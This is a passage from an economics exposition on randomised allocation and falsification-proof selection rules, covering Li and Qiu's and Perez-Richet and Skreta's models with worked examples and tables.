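Randomising lowers the average merit of the applicants who get places. Places inside the band go to applicants who are on average two thirds of the way up it, whereas strict ranking would give them to applicants between the cutoff and the top of the band. Multiplying the gap in average merit, d/3 − ηd²/4, by the share of places involved gives a loss of ηd³/6 − η²d⁴/8 per applicant. For a narrow band, the gain is roughly proportional to the width and the loss to its cube, so some randomising is always worthwhile when α is below 1.

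The planner chooses d to maximise

(1 − α)(d − ηd²/2) − α(ηd³/6 − η²d⁴/8)

The derivative of this expression is (1 − ηd) · (1 − α − αηd²/2), so the best width is

d = the smaller of 1/η and √(2(1 − α)/(αη))

If η is at least α/(2(1 − α)), the best band width is 1/η. The chance of a place then rises to 1 within the band, and nobody inflates. If η is lower, the chance jumps from ηd to 1 at the top of the band, and applicants just above it inflate to stay ahead. The formulas hold as long as the band does not start below merit 0 and the utility curve reaches 1 by merit 1.

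With c = 0.5 and η = 2, as in the earlier cutoff example, nobody inflates their report under the best rule for any α up to 0.8. The table gives matching efficiency and utility per applicant.

| Rule | Where chance decides | Matching efficiency | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | nowhere | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Best rule, α up to 0.8 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.365 | 0.5 |
| Best rule, α = 0.9 | 0.278 to 0.611 | 0.369 | 0.472 |
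| Pure lottery | everywhere | 0.25 | 0.5 |

For α up to 0.8, the planner doubles the applicants' utility and loses less than 3 percent of matching efficiency. A pure lottery loses a third of matching efficiency without raising the applicants' utility any further.

At α = 0.9 the planner allows a little inflation. An applicant with merit just below 0.611 has a two-thirds chance of a place, and everyone above 0.611 is sure of one if they send a signal of 0.778. Only applicants with merit between 0.611 and 0.778, a sixth of the pool, have to inflate to reach that signal. Under strict ranking, a place required a signal of 1, and half the pool inflated.

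No applicant is worse off on average than under strict ranking. For example, an applicant of merit 0.6 used to be sure of a place after spending effort worth 0.8, and now has a 70 percent chance without that effort. Utility rises from 0 to 0.5 at merit 0.5, and from 0.8 to 1 at merit 0.9. Applicants below merit 0.25 have no chance under either system, so nothing changes for them.

Li and Qiu liken this pattern to Director's law, the claim that public programmes mostly benefit the middle classes. The comparison is loose. The applicants who gain most have merit close to or somewhat above the cutoff, and in a housing programme, where merit means need, they might be poor families who are slightly less poor than others. University admission is a closer parallel. *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions* (Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues, 2026) considers pooling students with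 similar test ranks, and Li and Qiu cite it for its evidence from Turkey.

The rule without inflation saves effort worth 1/(2η) per applicant and lowers matching efficiency by 1/(24η²), wherever the cutoff lies, provided the band fits. If inflating becomes twice as hard, the lottery saves half as much effort and loses a quarter as much efficiency.

### Sloping odds and flat lotteries

Research funders that use lotteries usually accept the best proposals, reject the worst and give the rest an equal chance. In the example, suppose the planner wants a flat lottery like this for merits between 0.25 and 0.75, with a one-half chance of a place. Because the chance jumps at both edges, applicants will inflate their signals to cross them, so the planner has to require a signal of 0.5 to enter the lottery and a signal of 1 for a guaranteed place. Half the pool inflates, matching efficiency is 0.344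 and utility is 0.375. Both figures are lower than when the chance rises steadily across the same band. Narrowing the flat lottery to merits between 0.375 and 0.625 raises matching efficiency to 0.367 but leaves utility at 0.375.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, arrive at sloping odds for a different reason. They worry that a small change in one reviewer's score can move a proposal into or out of a flat lottery. In data from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, they find that a one-point change in a single review can shift an applicant's chance by more than 0.3 under existing designs. Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, multiplies each score by a fixed slope, adds the same constant to all of them, and then raises results below 0 to 0 and lowers those above 1 to 1. The constant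 is set so that the chances add up to the number of places. In one example with four candidates, two places and a slope of 2, the chances are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

For a large pool, the Clipped Linear Lottery with slope η is exactly Li and Qiu's rule without inflation. In a pool of any size, raising a score never raises the constant, so the applicant's chance rises by at most the slope times the increase. If the slope is no greater than η, applicants never gain by inflating their scores, whatever the others do. The planner does not need to know how merit is distributed, because the constant adjusts to the submitted scores.

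To fill exactly the available number of places, the planner can use systematic sampling, which Goldberg and colleagues suggest. The planner gives each applicant a stretch of a line as long as their chance of a place, with the stretches laid end to end. The planner then picks a random point in the first unit of length and marks it and every point a whole number of units further along. The applicants whose stretches contain a mark get the places.

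The two approaches set the slope differently. Goldberg and colleagues let the funder decide how much influence a single review may have, and prove that for a given limit their rule's worst-case loss of quality is close to the smallest possible. In Li and Qiu's model, the slope depends on how costly it is for applicants to exaggerate. A slope gentle enough for a funder worried about noisy reviewers may still be too steep to keep applicants honest, or gentler than honesty requires.

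### When the band reaches the top

If places are scarce, the band covers every winner. Suppose only a tenth of applicants can get places and η is still 2. Strict ranking then sets the bar at a signal of 1.4, so every winner has to inflate by at least 0.4, and the effort uses up 90 percent of the value of the places.

The best rule without inflation gives no chance to applicants with merit below 0.684 and only a 63 percent chance to an applicant of merit 1. Average merit among the winners falls from 0.95 to about 0.89, a larger loss than when half the pool gets places, but applicants waste no effort on inflation. This rule is best for any α up to about 0.86. The planner now randomises among the strongest applicants, because nearly all the competition is among them.

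### One place and many applicants

With a single place, competition among the strongest applicants uses up most of its value. Suppose 100 applicants compete for one place, with merit spread evenly from 0 to 1 and η equal to 1. In a winner-takes-all contest, an applicant of merit θ wins if all 99 rivals are weaker, which has probability θ⁹⁹. This probability rises more steeply than η only above merit 0.954, so on average about five of the 100 applicants inflate. An applicant of merit 1 is certain to win but has to send a signal of 1.945, which takes effort worth almost as much as the place and leaves a utility of 0.055. An applicant of merit 0.99 wins 37 percent of the time and puts in effort worth 0.32. The winner's average merit is 0.990, but the applicants' utilities sum to 0.158, so competition uses up 84 percent of the value of the place.

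The planner can avoid all of this waste by letting the odds of winning rise gently from merit 0.859 to merit 1, where they reach 14 percent. On average, about 14 applicants fall in that range. The winner's merit averages 0.953, and applicants' utilities sum to 1. Even the applicant of merit 1, who would have been certain to win the contest, prefers a 14 percent chance at no cost to a certain place at a cost of 0.945.

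The table compares the two rules as the number of applicants grows.

| Applicants | Merit of winner, contest | Summed utilities, contest | Merit of winner, no inflation | Summed utilities, no inflation | Average number in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 1 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.158 | 0.953 | 1 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.032 | 0.985 | 1 | 45 |

As the pool grows, the contest wastes almost the whole value of the place, while the merit lost by randomising shrinks towards zero. A larger pool has more applicants close to the top, so the planner can draw from a larger group whose members differ less in merit.

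If inflation is harder, the waste becomes serious only in larger pools, but it doesn't disappear. When η is 10 instead of 1, inflating by a tenth of the merit range costs as much as the place is worth, yet the contest among 100 applicants still wastes about 41 percent of its value. The rule without inflation wastes nothing and picks a winner whose merit averages 0.985.

If the prize is money, the planner may not need a lottery. Li and Qiu note in their companion paper that their results also hold for a divisible prize, with shares of the prize replacing chances of winning it. Instead of a 14 percent chance of a grant, the strongest applicant could receive 14 percent of it. That works only if the value of a share is proportional to its size, which is doubtful for a project that needs a full-time researcher or an expensive instrument.

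### The best rule looks like a contest but pays differently

With one place and enough applicants, the chance of winning under strict ranking rises faster at higher levels of merit, so the intervals come in the same order as in the two-applicant example. Li and Qiu prove that as the number of applicants grows, the no-tension interval at the bottom expands to cover the whole range of merit. Applicants in that interval have the same odds as in a winner-takes-all contest, so the form of the best rule approaches such a contest. Their introduction describes the efficient interval as the one that expands, but the theorem and its proof concern the no-tension interval.

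In the example, the efficient interval disappears. The rule without inflation is best for α up to 0.82 with 10 applicants, up to 0.93 with 100 and up to 0.98 with 1,000. A planner with α = 0.9 therefore accepts some inflation with 10 applicants but none with 100 or 1,000.

The rule differs from a contest only in a narrow range of merit at the top, but the winner almost always comes from that range, and that is where a contest would waste effort. With 100 applicants, the no-tension interval, where the rule matches a contest, covers every merit up to 0.859, but the place goes to someone in that interval less than once in a million times.

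The planner's payoff under the contest accordingly does not approach the payoff under the best rule. Li and Qiu show that for a large pool, the best rule's payoff divided by the contest's is at least

(αM + 1 − α) / (αM + (1 − α)(1 − 1/e))

or as close to this as one likes, where M is the highest possible merit and 1/e is about 0.37. The 1/e comes from the applicants strong enough that only one in n has higher merit. On average there is one such applicant in the pool, who wins the contest with a probability of at least about 1/e. But even an applicant of the highest merit ends up with almost no utility when the pool is large, so this person must be spending nearly all of that chance on effort.

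With M = 1, the guaranteed ratio is 1.23 at α = 0.5 and 1.04 at α = 0.9. These are lower bounds because they count only the effort of the very strongest applicants. In the example with 100 applicants, the actual ratios are 1.70 and 1.06. As the pool grows, the contest's summed utilities fall to 0, and the ratio with M = 1 approaches 1/α, which is 2 at α = 0.5 and 1.11 at α = 0.9.

### What an infinite pool leaves out

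Economists often simplify large contests by treating the applicants as a continuum, an infinite population in which each person is negligible. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Large Contests*, show that this approximates contests with many players and prizes well. By the law of large numbers, each level of effort leads almost certainly to a particular prize, and the players of the highest type win the best prizes.

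The 2013 draft of Olszewski and Siegel's *Large Contests* illustrates this with a contest that has half as many identical prizes as players, whose valuations of a prize are spread evenly from 0 to 1. In the continuum, everyone who values a prize at more than 1/2 bids 1/2 and everyone else bids nothing. In a finite contest, the players just above the cutoff choose bids at random from a wide interval, and some of them bid very differently from the continuum prediction. But these players become a negligible share of the pool as the contest grows. The same is true of the cutoff example, so the formula for the band is a sound guide for large university admission or housing programmes.

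In the later paper *Performance-Maximizing Contests*, Olszewski and Siegel (2017) state that the approximation is guaranteed to hold for all but a small fraction of players. With a single place, that fraction can include everyone with a realistic chance, because only about five applicants in a pool of 100 inflate in a winner-takes-all contest, and about seven in a pool of 1,000. The problem is also hard to see in averages per applicant. As the pool for one place grows, each applicant's average utility tends to zero under any rule, so the difference between a contest and a lottery seems to vanish, although it grows when measured per place.

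Li and Qiu contrast their result with the literature on contests, in which winner-takes-all schemes often appear optimal. The results differ partly because Li and Qiu's planner sees effort as waste to be avoided, while *Performance-maximizing large contests* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2020) studies planners who want effort, such as firms that run sales competitions. If effort costs rise linearly and contestants are risk neutral, such a planner should spend its budget on as many prizes of the highest permitted value as it can buy. As that highest value rises, the best scheme approaches a single grand prize. If each additional unit of effort is harder than the last and larger prizes bring diminishing benefits, it is best to offer many prizes of different values.

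A planner who wants effort may also use a lottery. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (Valvassori Bolgè, 2026) studies a continuum of identical agents whose effort the planner values. If the planner can observe effort exactly or with only a little noise, the best rule is to draw lots among everyone who reaches a threshold, because people who would stay out of a stricter contest then take part. With more noise, the planner should reward the best performers. People work to reach the threshold because their odds jump there. A planner who regards the effort as waste needs odds that rise gradually.

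### When randomising beats strict ranking

Li and Qiu's results for large pools depend on the following conditions, as well as the basic assumptions that a place is worth the same to everyone and that the planner keeps to the announced rule.

1. *The planner gives the applicants' welfare some weight.* In other words, α is below 1.
2. *The odds under strict ranking rise faster than η somewhere.* With one place and evenly spread merit, this requires the number of rivals to exceed η, so even a costly lie becomes worthwhile in a large enough pool.
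3. *Merit has a highest possible value, and applicants are spread fairly evenly below it.* Formally, the density of merit must lie between two positive bounds and must not fall too steeply.
4. *Everyone faces the same cost of inflating.* Merit also follows the same distribution for each applicant.

Li and Qiu say that their main insights survive without the bounds on density, but the one-place result depends on merit having an upper limit. With 100 applicants and merit spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best applicant is on average 0.01 ahead of the next. If merit instead follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has no upper limit, the average lead is 1 however many people apply. Under strict ranking with 100 applicants, an applicant's chance of winning then rises by at most 0.37 per unit of merit, and adding applicants does not make the rise steeper. With η = 1 nobody inflates,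 so the planner should pick the best applicant. For a fellowship committee, the number of applicants therefore matters less than whether the top candidates are nearly equal or a few stand far above the rest.

Equal costs are the least realistic condition, since some applicants have better advisers or fewer scruples than others. Li and Qiu leave open whether randomising is still optimal when costs differ, but in at least some cases unequal costs strengthen the argument for it. Suppose there are places for half of a large pool, with merit spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half the applicants have an η of 1 and half an η of 4, and the planner cannot tell them apart. To fill the places by strict ranking, the planner must set the bar at a signal of 1.125. Applicants with an η of 1, who can inflate their signals more easily, clear it if their merit is above 0.125, so seven in eight of them get places.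 The others need a merit of 0.875, so only one in eight gets a place. Matching efficiency is 0.305 per applicant. If the planner instead gives each applicant a chance equal to the signal, everyone can report honestly and matching efficiency rises to 0.333, so even a planner who cares only about merit would choose the lottery here. Applicants' average utility also rises, from 0.21 to 0.5.

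## Rules that give nobody a reason to falsify

The lottery in the last example leaves even the best liars with no reason to inflate their signals. Perez-Richet and Skreta make this a requirement and look for the rule that picks the best winners among all the rules that meet it. A public body may insist on honesty for reasons besides sparing applicants wasted effort. A scandal can make a scheme politically untenable, and dishonesty can spread, as research on tax evasion in Italy suggests.

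### A limit on how fast chances can rise

Perez-Richet and Skreta consider a population so large that each applicant is negligible. Every applicant has a natural score s, the score they get without interfering, and can submit a different score t at a cost c(t|s). Every applicant values a prize at 1. The planner cares about an applicant's worth, which the natural score predicts only imperfectly, roughly as exam marks predict success at university. Applicants with the same natural score can differ in worth, but their average worth, w(s), rises with s.

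The number of prizes may be unlimited. A green label, for example, costs almost nothing to award, and the planner only wants to keep it from the wrong firms. The planner therefore compares an applicant's worth with an outside option, the value of not awarding the prize. Applicants are eligible if their average worth exceeds the outside option, and the difference is the surplus from giving them a prize. If prizes are scarce, the planner raises the outside option until the number awarded matches the number available, and the same solution applies.

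A rule q gives a chance q(t) of a prize to anyone who submits the score t. It is falsification-proof if, for every pair of scores,

q(t) − q(s) ≤ c(t|s)

A rule gives nobody a reason to falsify if an applicant with natural score s never gains more by submitting a different score t than it costs to do so. This constraint also limits inequality, since the chances of two applicants can differ by at most what it would cost one to pass for the other. Asking applicants for more information would not help the planner, because those with the same score would all give whichever answer brought the best chance.

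The ideal rule would give a prize to everyone above the eligibility threshold and to nobody below it. But any fixed cutoff gives applicants just below it a reason to falsify, so the chance of a prize has to rise gradually.

### Where the chances rise

Perez-Richet and Skreta illustrate their results with scores spread evenly from −3 to 2. An applicant's worth equals their score, and the outside option is worth 0. The two fifths of applicants with scores above 0 are eligible.

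Under the best rule, an applicant's chance of a place rises over an interval that contains the threshold, and the average surplus within that interval is zero. To see why the average is zero, suppose the planner adds a small constant to the chance of everyone in the interval. Differences between their chances stay the same, so apart from small adjustments at the two ends, nobody has a new reason to falsify. If the applicants in the interval were worth more than the outside option on average, this change would raise total surplus, and if they were worth less, subtracting the constant would. Neither change can improve the best rule, so the average must be zero.

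In the example, the interval extends equally far on both sides of 0. If applicants were twice as dense below the threshold as above it, the interval would have to extend about 1.4 times as far above as below to keep the balance. The planner wants the interval to be as narrow as possible, but the chance of getting a place can rise from 0 to 1 within it only if falsifying over that distance is costly enough to deter applicants.

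### When each further lie costs more

The shape of the rule inside the interval depends on how the cost of falsifying grows. Suppose two applicants with different natural scores are both falsifying, and each raises the submitted score further, from t to t′. The cost has *increasing differences* if this extra step costs the applicant with the higher natural score at least as much as it costs the other, and *decreasing differences* if it costs that applicant at most as much.

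These definitions are easier to interpret when the cost depends only on the size of the lie, so that c(t|s) = C(t − s). For any given reported score, the applicant with the higher natural score then tells the smaller lie. Differences are decreasing if each further unit of falsification costs more than the one before, as when students memorise answers to harder and harder test questions. They are increasing if each further unit costs less, as with software that cheats an emissions test, which costs a lot to develop but little more to falsify the results further.

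With decreasing differences, a long lie costs at least as much as the short lies that add up to it. A rule that makes the shortest lies pointless therefore makes all lies pointless, so the planner only has to compare neighbouring scores. At each score, the chance of a place rises at a rate equal to the marginal cost of beginning to exaggerate from that score. If the cost depends only on the size of the lie, the chance rises in a straight line with slope C′(0).

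Suppose the probability of detection is π times the size x of the lie, and the fine is φ₀ + φx. The expected fine is then πx(φ₀ + φx), and its slope at x = 0 is πφ₀. Raising φ greatly increases the expected fine for large lies but barely changes it for small ones, so it does not let the planner use a steeper rule. That requires a higher φ₀ or closer checking (a higher π).

If the cost of a lie is the square of its size, the marginal cost of lying is zero at the truth (C′(0) = 0). A falsification-proof rule then cannot let an applicant's chance of a place depend on the score at all. If places are unlimited, the planner admits everyone when the average applicant is worth more than the outside option, and no one otherwise. If the number of places is fixed, the only falsification-proof rule is a pure lottery.

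### When each further lie costs less

With increasing differences, the planner has to worry about large lies. Suppose falsifying by x costs log(1 + x)/log 4. Lying by one unit then costs 0.5, by two units about 0.79 and by three units 1, so nobody lies by more than three units.

The interval contains as much surplus above the threshold as shortfall below it, so each unit of surplus at some score t can be paired with a unit of shortfall at some score s. The planner gains q(t) from the first and loses q(s) on the second, so the pair contributes q(t) − q(s). Under a falsification-proof rule, this difference is at most c(t|s), the cost of falsifying from s to t. The planner's net gain from the interval therefore cannot exceed the total cost of falsifying from each lower score to its partner. This holds for every way of forming the pairs, so the pairing with the lowest total cost gives the tightest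 limit.

Finding the pairing with the lowest total cost is a classical problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving goods to where they are needed at the lowest cost. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that with increasing differences, the solution pairs scores just below the threshold with scores just above it, and scores far below with scores far above. In the example, pairing −0.5 with 0.5 and −1 with 1 costs 0.50 + 0.79 = 1.29. Pairing −0.5 with 1 and −1 with 0.5 instead produces two lies of 1.5 units, which cost 0.66 each, or 1.32 in total.

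The best rule reaches the limit by making the constraint hold with equality for every pair. Each applicant below the threshold would break even by falsifying up to their partner's score and lose by falsifying to any other score above the threshold. In the example, an applicant y above the threshold has a ½ + ½C(2y) chance of a place, and one y below it has a ½ − ½C(2y) chance. The table compares this rule with the best rule for a straight-line cost under which a lie of three units also costs 1.

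| Score | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each further lie costs less | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Every lie costs the same per unit | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |

The first rule is S-shaped and rises mostly near the threshold, so it is closer to the ideal step than the straight line is. A linear cost belongs to both classes, and both solutions then give a line with slope η, as in the band for evenly spread merit.

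Some lies, such as a false address, cost about the same whatever their size. In the Online Appendix to their paper, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026) add a fixed cost k to each lie and show that an applicant's chance of a place can then jump by k at the threshold without giving anyone a reason to lie. If k is at least 1, the full value of a place, the step rule is falsification-proof. Suppose that a false address costs 0.4 of the value of a school place, that there are places for half the applicants, and that merit falls evenly with distance. The best falsification-proof rule gives the nearer half a 70 percent chance and the farther half a 30 percent chance. With places for only a tenth of applicants, it gives the nearest quarter a 40 percent chance each and everyone else none.

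### Why surplus alone calls for falsification

A planner who cares only about surplus can do better by letting applicants falsify. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, work out the best rule for such a planner. If falsifying by x in the earlier example instead costs log(1 + x)/log 3, a lie of two units costs 1.

1. The planner sets the standard for a prize at a score of 2, the highest in the population, although anyone above 0 is eligible.
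2. An applicant with a score of 0.5 can reach the standard at a cost of 0.83 and does so, because the prize is worth 1.
3. An applicant with a score of −0.5 would have to spend 1.14 and does not try.
4. Everyone above 0 therefore gets a prize and nobody below 0 does, which is exactly what the planner wanted.

Eligible applicants start closer to the standard, so the effort of falsifying separates them from ineligible ones. A rule that gives nobody a reason to falsify cannot use this effort, because nobody falsifies under it. Perez-Richet and Skreta call falsification that separates applicants in this way productive falsification, and prove that every surplus-maximising rule must induce it. The bar at 1 in the cutoff example worked in the same way.

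When applicants are willing to lie by more, even the highest possible standard does not keep out all the ineligible ones. If they will lie by up to three units, as assumed earlier, those between −1 and 0 would also falsify up to 2. To prevent this, the planner has to give them some chance of a prize for reporting honestly, rising to 0.21 just below the threshold. If applicants will lie by more than four units, the planner also has to reduce the chance of a prize at the standard to below 1.

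The planner can extend the same graded chances to eligible scores below the standard, so that these applicants are also indifferent between honesty and falsifying. This rule is falsification-proof in the strict sense that nobody gains by falsifying, but the planner still relies on eligible applicants to falsify and ineligible ones not to. The planner can avoid depending on how indifferent people behave by lowering the chances at scores between the threshold and the standard, which makes eligible applicants strictly prefer to falsify.

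### The price of honesty and its value

Insisting that everyone report honestly lowers the planner's surplus and raises applicants' utility. Perez-Richet and Skreta call the percentage loss the price of honesty and the percentage gain the value of honesty. They calculate both for the example with scores from −3 to 2. With the cost log(1 + x)/log 3, the two rules compare as follows.

| Score | Utility under the honest rule | Chance when falsification is allowed | Cost of falsifying | Utility when falsification is allowed |
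|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both rules award prizes to two fifths of the population. Under the honest rule, about a tenth of the prizes go to ineligible applicants, most of them close to the threshold, and surplus per applicant falls by 6.25 percent, from 0.4 to 0.375. Applicants' average utility rises by 144 percent, from 0.164 to 0.4, because they no longer spend 59 percent of the prizes' value on falsifying.

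The trade-off improves when the first part of a lie costs more and the rest costs less. Under all three cost functions in the next table, a lie of two units costs exactly 1. Perez-Richet and Skreta report the figures for the last two, and those in the first row come from applying their formulas to a straight-line cost.

| Cost of falsifying by x | Cost of the first unit | Price of honesty | Value of honesty |
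|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0.50 | 8.3% | 100% |
| log(1 + x)/log 3 | 0.63 | 6.25% | 144% |
| 1.5x/(1 + x) | 0.75 | 4.4% | 209% |

If the first lie is costly, the honest rule can come close to the ideal step, while the rule that allows falsification makes even applicants near the standard incur large costs to reach it. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that if this contrast is strong enough, the price of honesty can be arbitrarily small and its value arbitrarily large. This does not hold when falsifying is so costly that the planner can set the standard below the highest score. Applicants above the standard then incur no falsification costs under either rule, which limits what honesty can save. In the example, if nobody will lie by more than one unit, the value of honesty stays below 100 percent.

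These figures assume that scores are evenly spread, that worth rises one for one with the score, and that the cost of a lie depends only on its size. They are also maximums. The value of honesty is highest when a lie from the threshold to the top score costs exactly the value of the prize, because every eligible applicant then has to falsify all the way to the top. The value still exceeds the price in all the paper's calculations for easier and harder falsification, but by less.

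The comparison also favors honesty in one respect, because the alternative is a rule chosen by a planner who gives applicants' effort no weight. A planner who gave it even a little weight would choose a less wasteful rule, so honesty would save less.

The two percentages measure different things, so a 144 percent gain in utility does not automatically outweigh a 6.25 percent loss in merit. A planner has to weigh a loss of 0.025 in merit against a gain of 0.236 in utility. With the weight α from Li and Qiu's model, the honest rule is better than the rule that induces falsification if α is below about 0.90. The percentage loss in merit also depends on the baseline. In the cutoff example, the rule without inflation reduced the winners' total merit by less than 3 percent, but the same loss is 8.3 percent of the surplus, which counts only merit above the cutoff.

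Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that with increasing differences, applicants at every score are at least as well off under the honest rule, and many are strictly better off. Ineligible applicants have a better chance of a prize, and eligible ones lose some chance but save enough effort to outweigh that loss. In the earlier version of the paper, from 2025, they specify that the result is for schemes with no limit on prizes and no quotas. In the example, a limit at two fifths of the population would change nothing, because both rules already award that many prizes. People who benefit from accurate selection, such as consumers who rely on a green label, are worse off.

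### When honesty is best overall

To find out when a planner should choose honesty without being required to, Perez-Richet and Skreta let the planner maximise

surplus + ζ · applicants' utility − ξ · harm that falsification does to others

where ζ and ξ are weights, and the harm is proportional to what applicants spend on falsifying. Take the score at which worth falls short of the outside option by ζ, and the score at which it exceeds the outside option by ξ. If falsifying from the lower of these scores to the higher one costs at least 1, the honest rule is the best of all rules.

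Because applicants' utility counts, giving someone a prize is worth ζ more than the surplus alone, so the planner lowers the eligibility threshold to the first of the two scores. An applicant above this new threshold can receive the prize for certain without falsifying if imitating them would cost applicants at the threshold at least 1.

The applicants in between could get a better chance of a prize by falsifying. Under a falsification-proof rule, each unit of effort raises that chance by exactly one unit, because applicants who falsify must be indifferent. Per unit, the planner gains the applicant's surplus plus ζ from the extra chance and loses ζ + ξ from the effort. The planner therefore benefits from falsification only by applicants whose surplus exceeds ξ, and the condition ensures that all of them already receive the prize for certain.

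A rule that gives nobody a reason to falsify is thus more likely to be best if falsifying is costly, or if the planner cares more about applicants or about the harm to others. Either concern can be enough without the other. A weak link between score and worth also favours such a rule, because there is then little point in making applicants struggle for a higher score. In the condition, worth changes slowly with the score, so the two scores lie further apart.

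In the example where nobody lies by more than two units, the condition requires ζ + ξ to be at least 2. If the planner ignores the harm to others, this means α is at most one third, which is a strong concern for applicants. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the cutoff example, it guarantees that honesty is best for α up to two thirds, while the exact solution with many applicants puts the limit at 0.8.

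The result holds only under increasing differences, and complete honesty can be a poor choice otherwise. Suppose falsifying costs the square of the lie, merit is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and there are places for half the applicants. The only honest rule is a pure lottery. If the chance of a place instead rises by 0.2 for each unit of score, everyone inflates by 0.1, at a cost of 0.01 each. The ranking is unchanged, and the chance of a place runs from 0.4 for the least deserving to 0.6 for the most. Matching efficiency rises by about 0.017 per applicant, so a planner with α above 0.375 prefers this rule to the lottery. Halving the slope would halve the efficiency gain but cut the cost of falsifying to a quarter, so for any α above 0 some slope improves on complete honesty. Li and Qiu's finding that a planner should never just reduce inflation probably depends on their straight-line cost.

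### When falsifying gets easier

Perez-Richet and Skreta divide the cost of every lie by a number γ, which they call gaming ability, so a higher γ makes the score easier to game. The table shows the best honest rule in the example with scores from −3 to 2, as the longest lie anyone would tell grows from 1 to 10 units. The cost of a lie again grows with the logarithm of 1 + x.

| Longest worthwhile lie | Chance at −1 | Chance at 0 | Chance at 1 | Chance at 2 |
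|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

At first, easier gaming flattens the rule, which helps applicants with low scores and hurts those with high ones. Once applicants are willing to lie by more than four units, the interval cannot widen further, and the chance of a prize can no longer rise from 0 to 1. The planner can then no longer both guarantee prizes to the highest scores and always reject the lowest. Here the average applicant is worth less than the outside option, so the planner keeps rejecting the lowest scores, and making gaming even easier lowers everyone else's chance. If the average applicant were worth more, the planner would keep guaranteeing prizes to the highest scores, and easier gaming would raise the chances of everyone below them.

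When the number of places is fixed, the planner cannot respond by awarding more or fewer of them. Easier lying may then again help low scorers at the expense of high scorers.

Applicants also differ in how easily they can falsify and how much they value the prize. The online appendix shows that if the planner cannot observe these differences, the rule has to deter the applicants who find falsifying easiest or value the prize most, and the same rule applies to everyone. Skilled liars therefore affect everyone else's chances even if they never falsify. As long as falsifying is fairly hard for them, their presence helps honest applicants with low scores and harms honest applicants with high ones. A planner who does not know how hard falsifying is can use the same rule to guard against the worst case.

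When the planner can tell groups apart, it can give each group its own rule, and a change in one group can affect another. In an online appendix example, two equally large groups compete for prizes that only a fifth of the population can receive, and the cost of falsifying quadruples for the first group. Its scores become more reliable, so the planner awards it more of the prizes, and the second group's chances fall at every score. If a quota reserves 80 percent of the prizes for the second group, its members lose nothing. High scorers in the first group still gain, but their gain now comes entirely from low scorers in the same group.

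### Large populations and finite competition

Li and Qiu assume that the cost of misreporting is linear, which lets them say exactly when the planner should accept inflated reports, and from whom. Perez-Richet and Skreta allow much more general costs, but they mainly describe the best rule among those that give nobody a reason to falsify, and give only a sufficient condition for that rule to be the best overall.

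Perez-Richet and Skreta assume a very large population, where an applicant's chance depends only on their own score, so they can solve the problem as if there were a single applicant. In Li and Qiu's model, the chance also depends on which rivals apply. This alone can make strict ranking falsification-proof, as in the example with six applicants for three places.

Li and Qiu's planner has to keep to the announced rule. Perez-Richet and Skreta assume less about the planner's powers. In the 2025 version of their paper, they show that a certifier who issues test results but leaves the decision to someone else can achieve the same outcome as a planner who allocates the prizes. This suits emissions labels and professional certificates, where buyers or employers decide what to do with the result.

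## When a deterministic rule is better

Strict ranking is best when the planner gives no weight to applicants' welfare. In the money-burning model, a contest beats a lottery when a few people want the place far more than the rest. A deterministic rule can also be better under different assumptions from Li and Qiu's about effort, evidence, the applicants and the planner's own reliability.

### When effort makes applicants better

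Applicants' effort can raise their merit and not just their score, as when a student learns by studying for an entrance exam or a factory cleans up before an inspection. *Non-Market Allocation Mechanisms* (Augias and Perez-Richet, 2023) models this case, assuming that the cost of an improvement grows with the square of its size and that the planner values the merit winners have after improving. It proves that a pass-fail cutoff is the best rule, even though a cutoff gives applicants far above the bar no reason to improve, while odds that rise with merit would reward every extra unit.

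In the earlier population, merit is spread evenly from −3 to 2, and the planner can award any number of places and wants to admit people above 0. Suppose improving by one unit costs an applicant 1, the full value of a place. With the cutoff at 0, applicants between −1 and 0 improve to exactly 0, where admitting them adds nothing to the planner's surplus, which is 0.4 per applicant. Raising the cutoff to 1 leads everyone between 0 and 1 to improve to 1, which increases the surplus to 0.5.

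The best cutoff is 1. If the planner raises the cutoff by a tiny amount, the applicants up to one unit below it, a fifth of the population, all improve by that much more. But those at the bottom of this group give up, and for each of them the planner loses merit equal to the cutoff. With evenly spread merit, the gain and the loss balance when the cutoff is 1.

The result reverses because flattening the odds now discourages some of the improvement the planner wants. Random odds encourage the strongest applicants to improve, but the planner also turns away some people who have already improved, and weaker applicants who would have worked for a certain place will not work as hard for an uncertain one. Augias and Perez-Richet assume that higher merit is no more common than lower merit within the relevant range. There are then too few strong applicants for their extra improvement to make up for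 these losses. The assumption suits a selective university that admits from the upper tail of a bell curve. The theorem doesn't cover a planner whose cutoff falls where higher merit is more common than lower merit.

They also show that a cutoff remains best when places are limited and when the planner cares about applicants' welfare, but they treat these two extensions separately. A planner with unlimited places can help applicants by lowering the bar and admitting more. If the number of places is fixed, lowering the bar only means that more applicants qualify than can be admitted.

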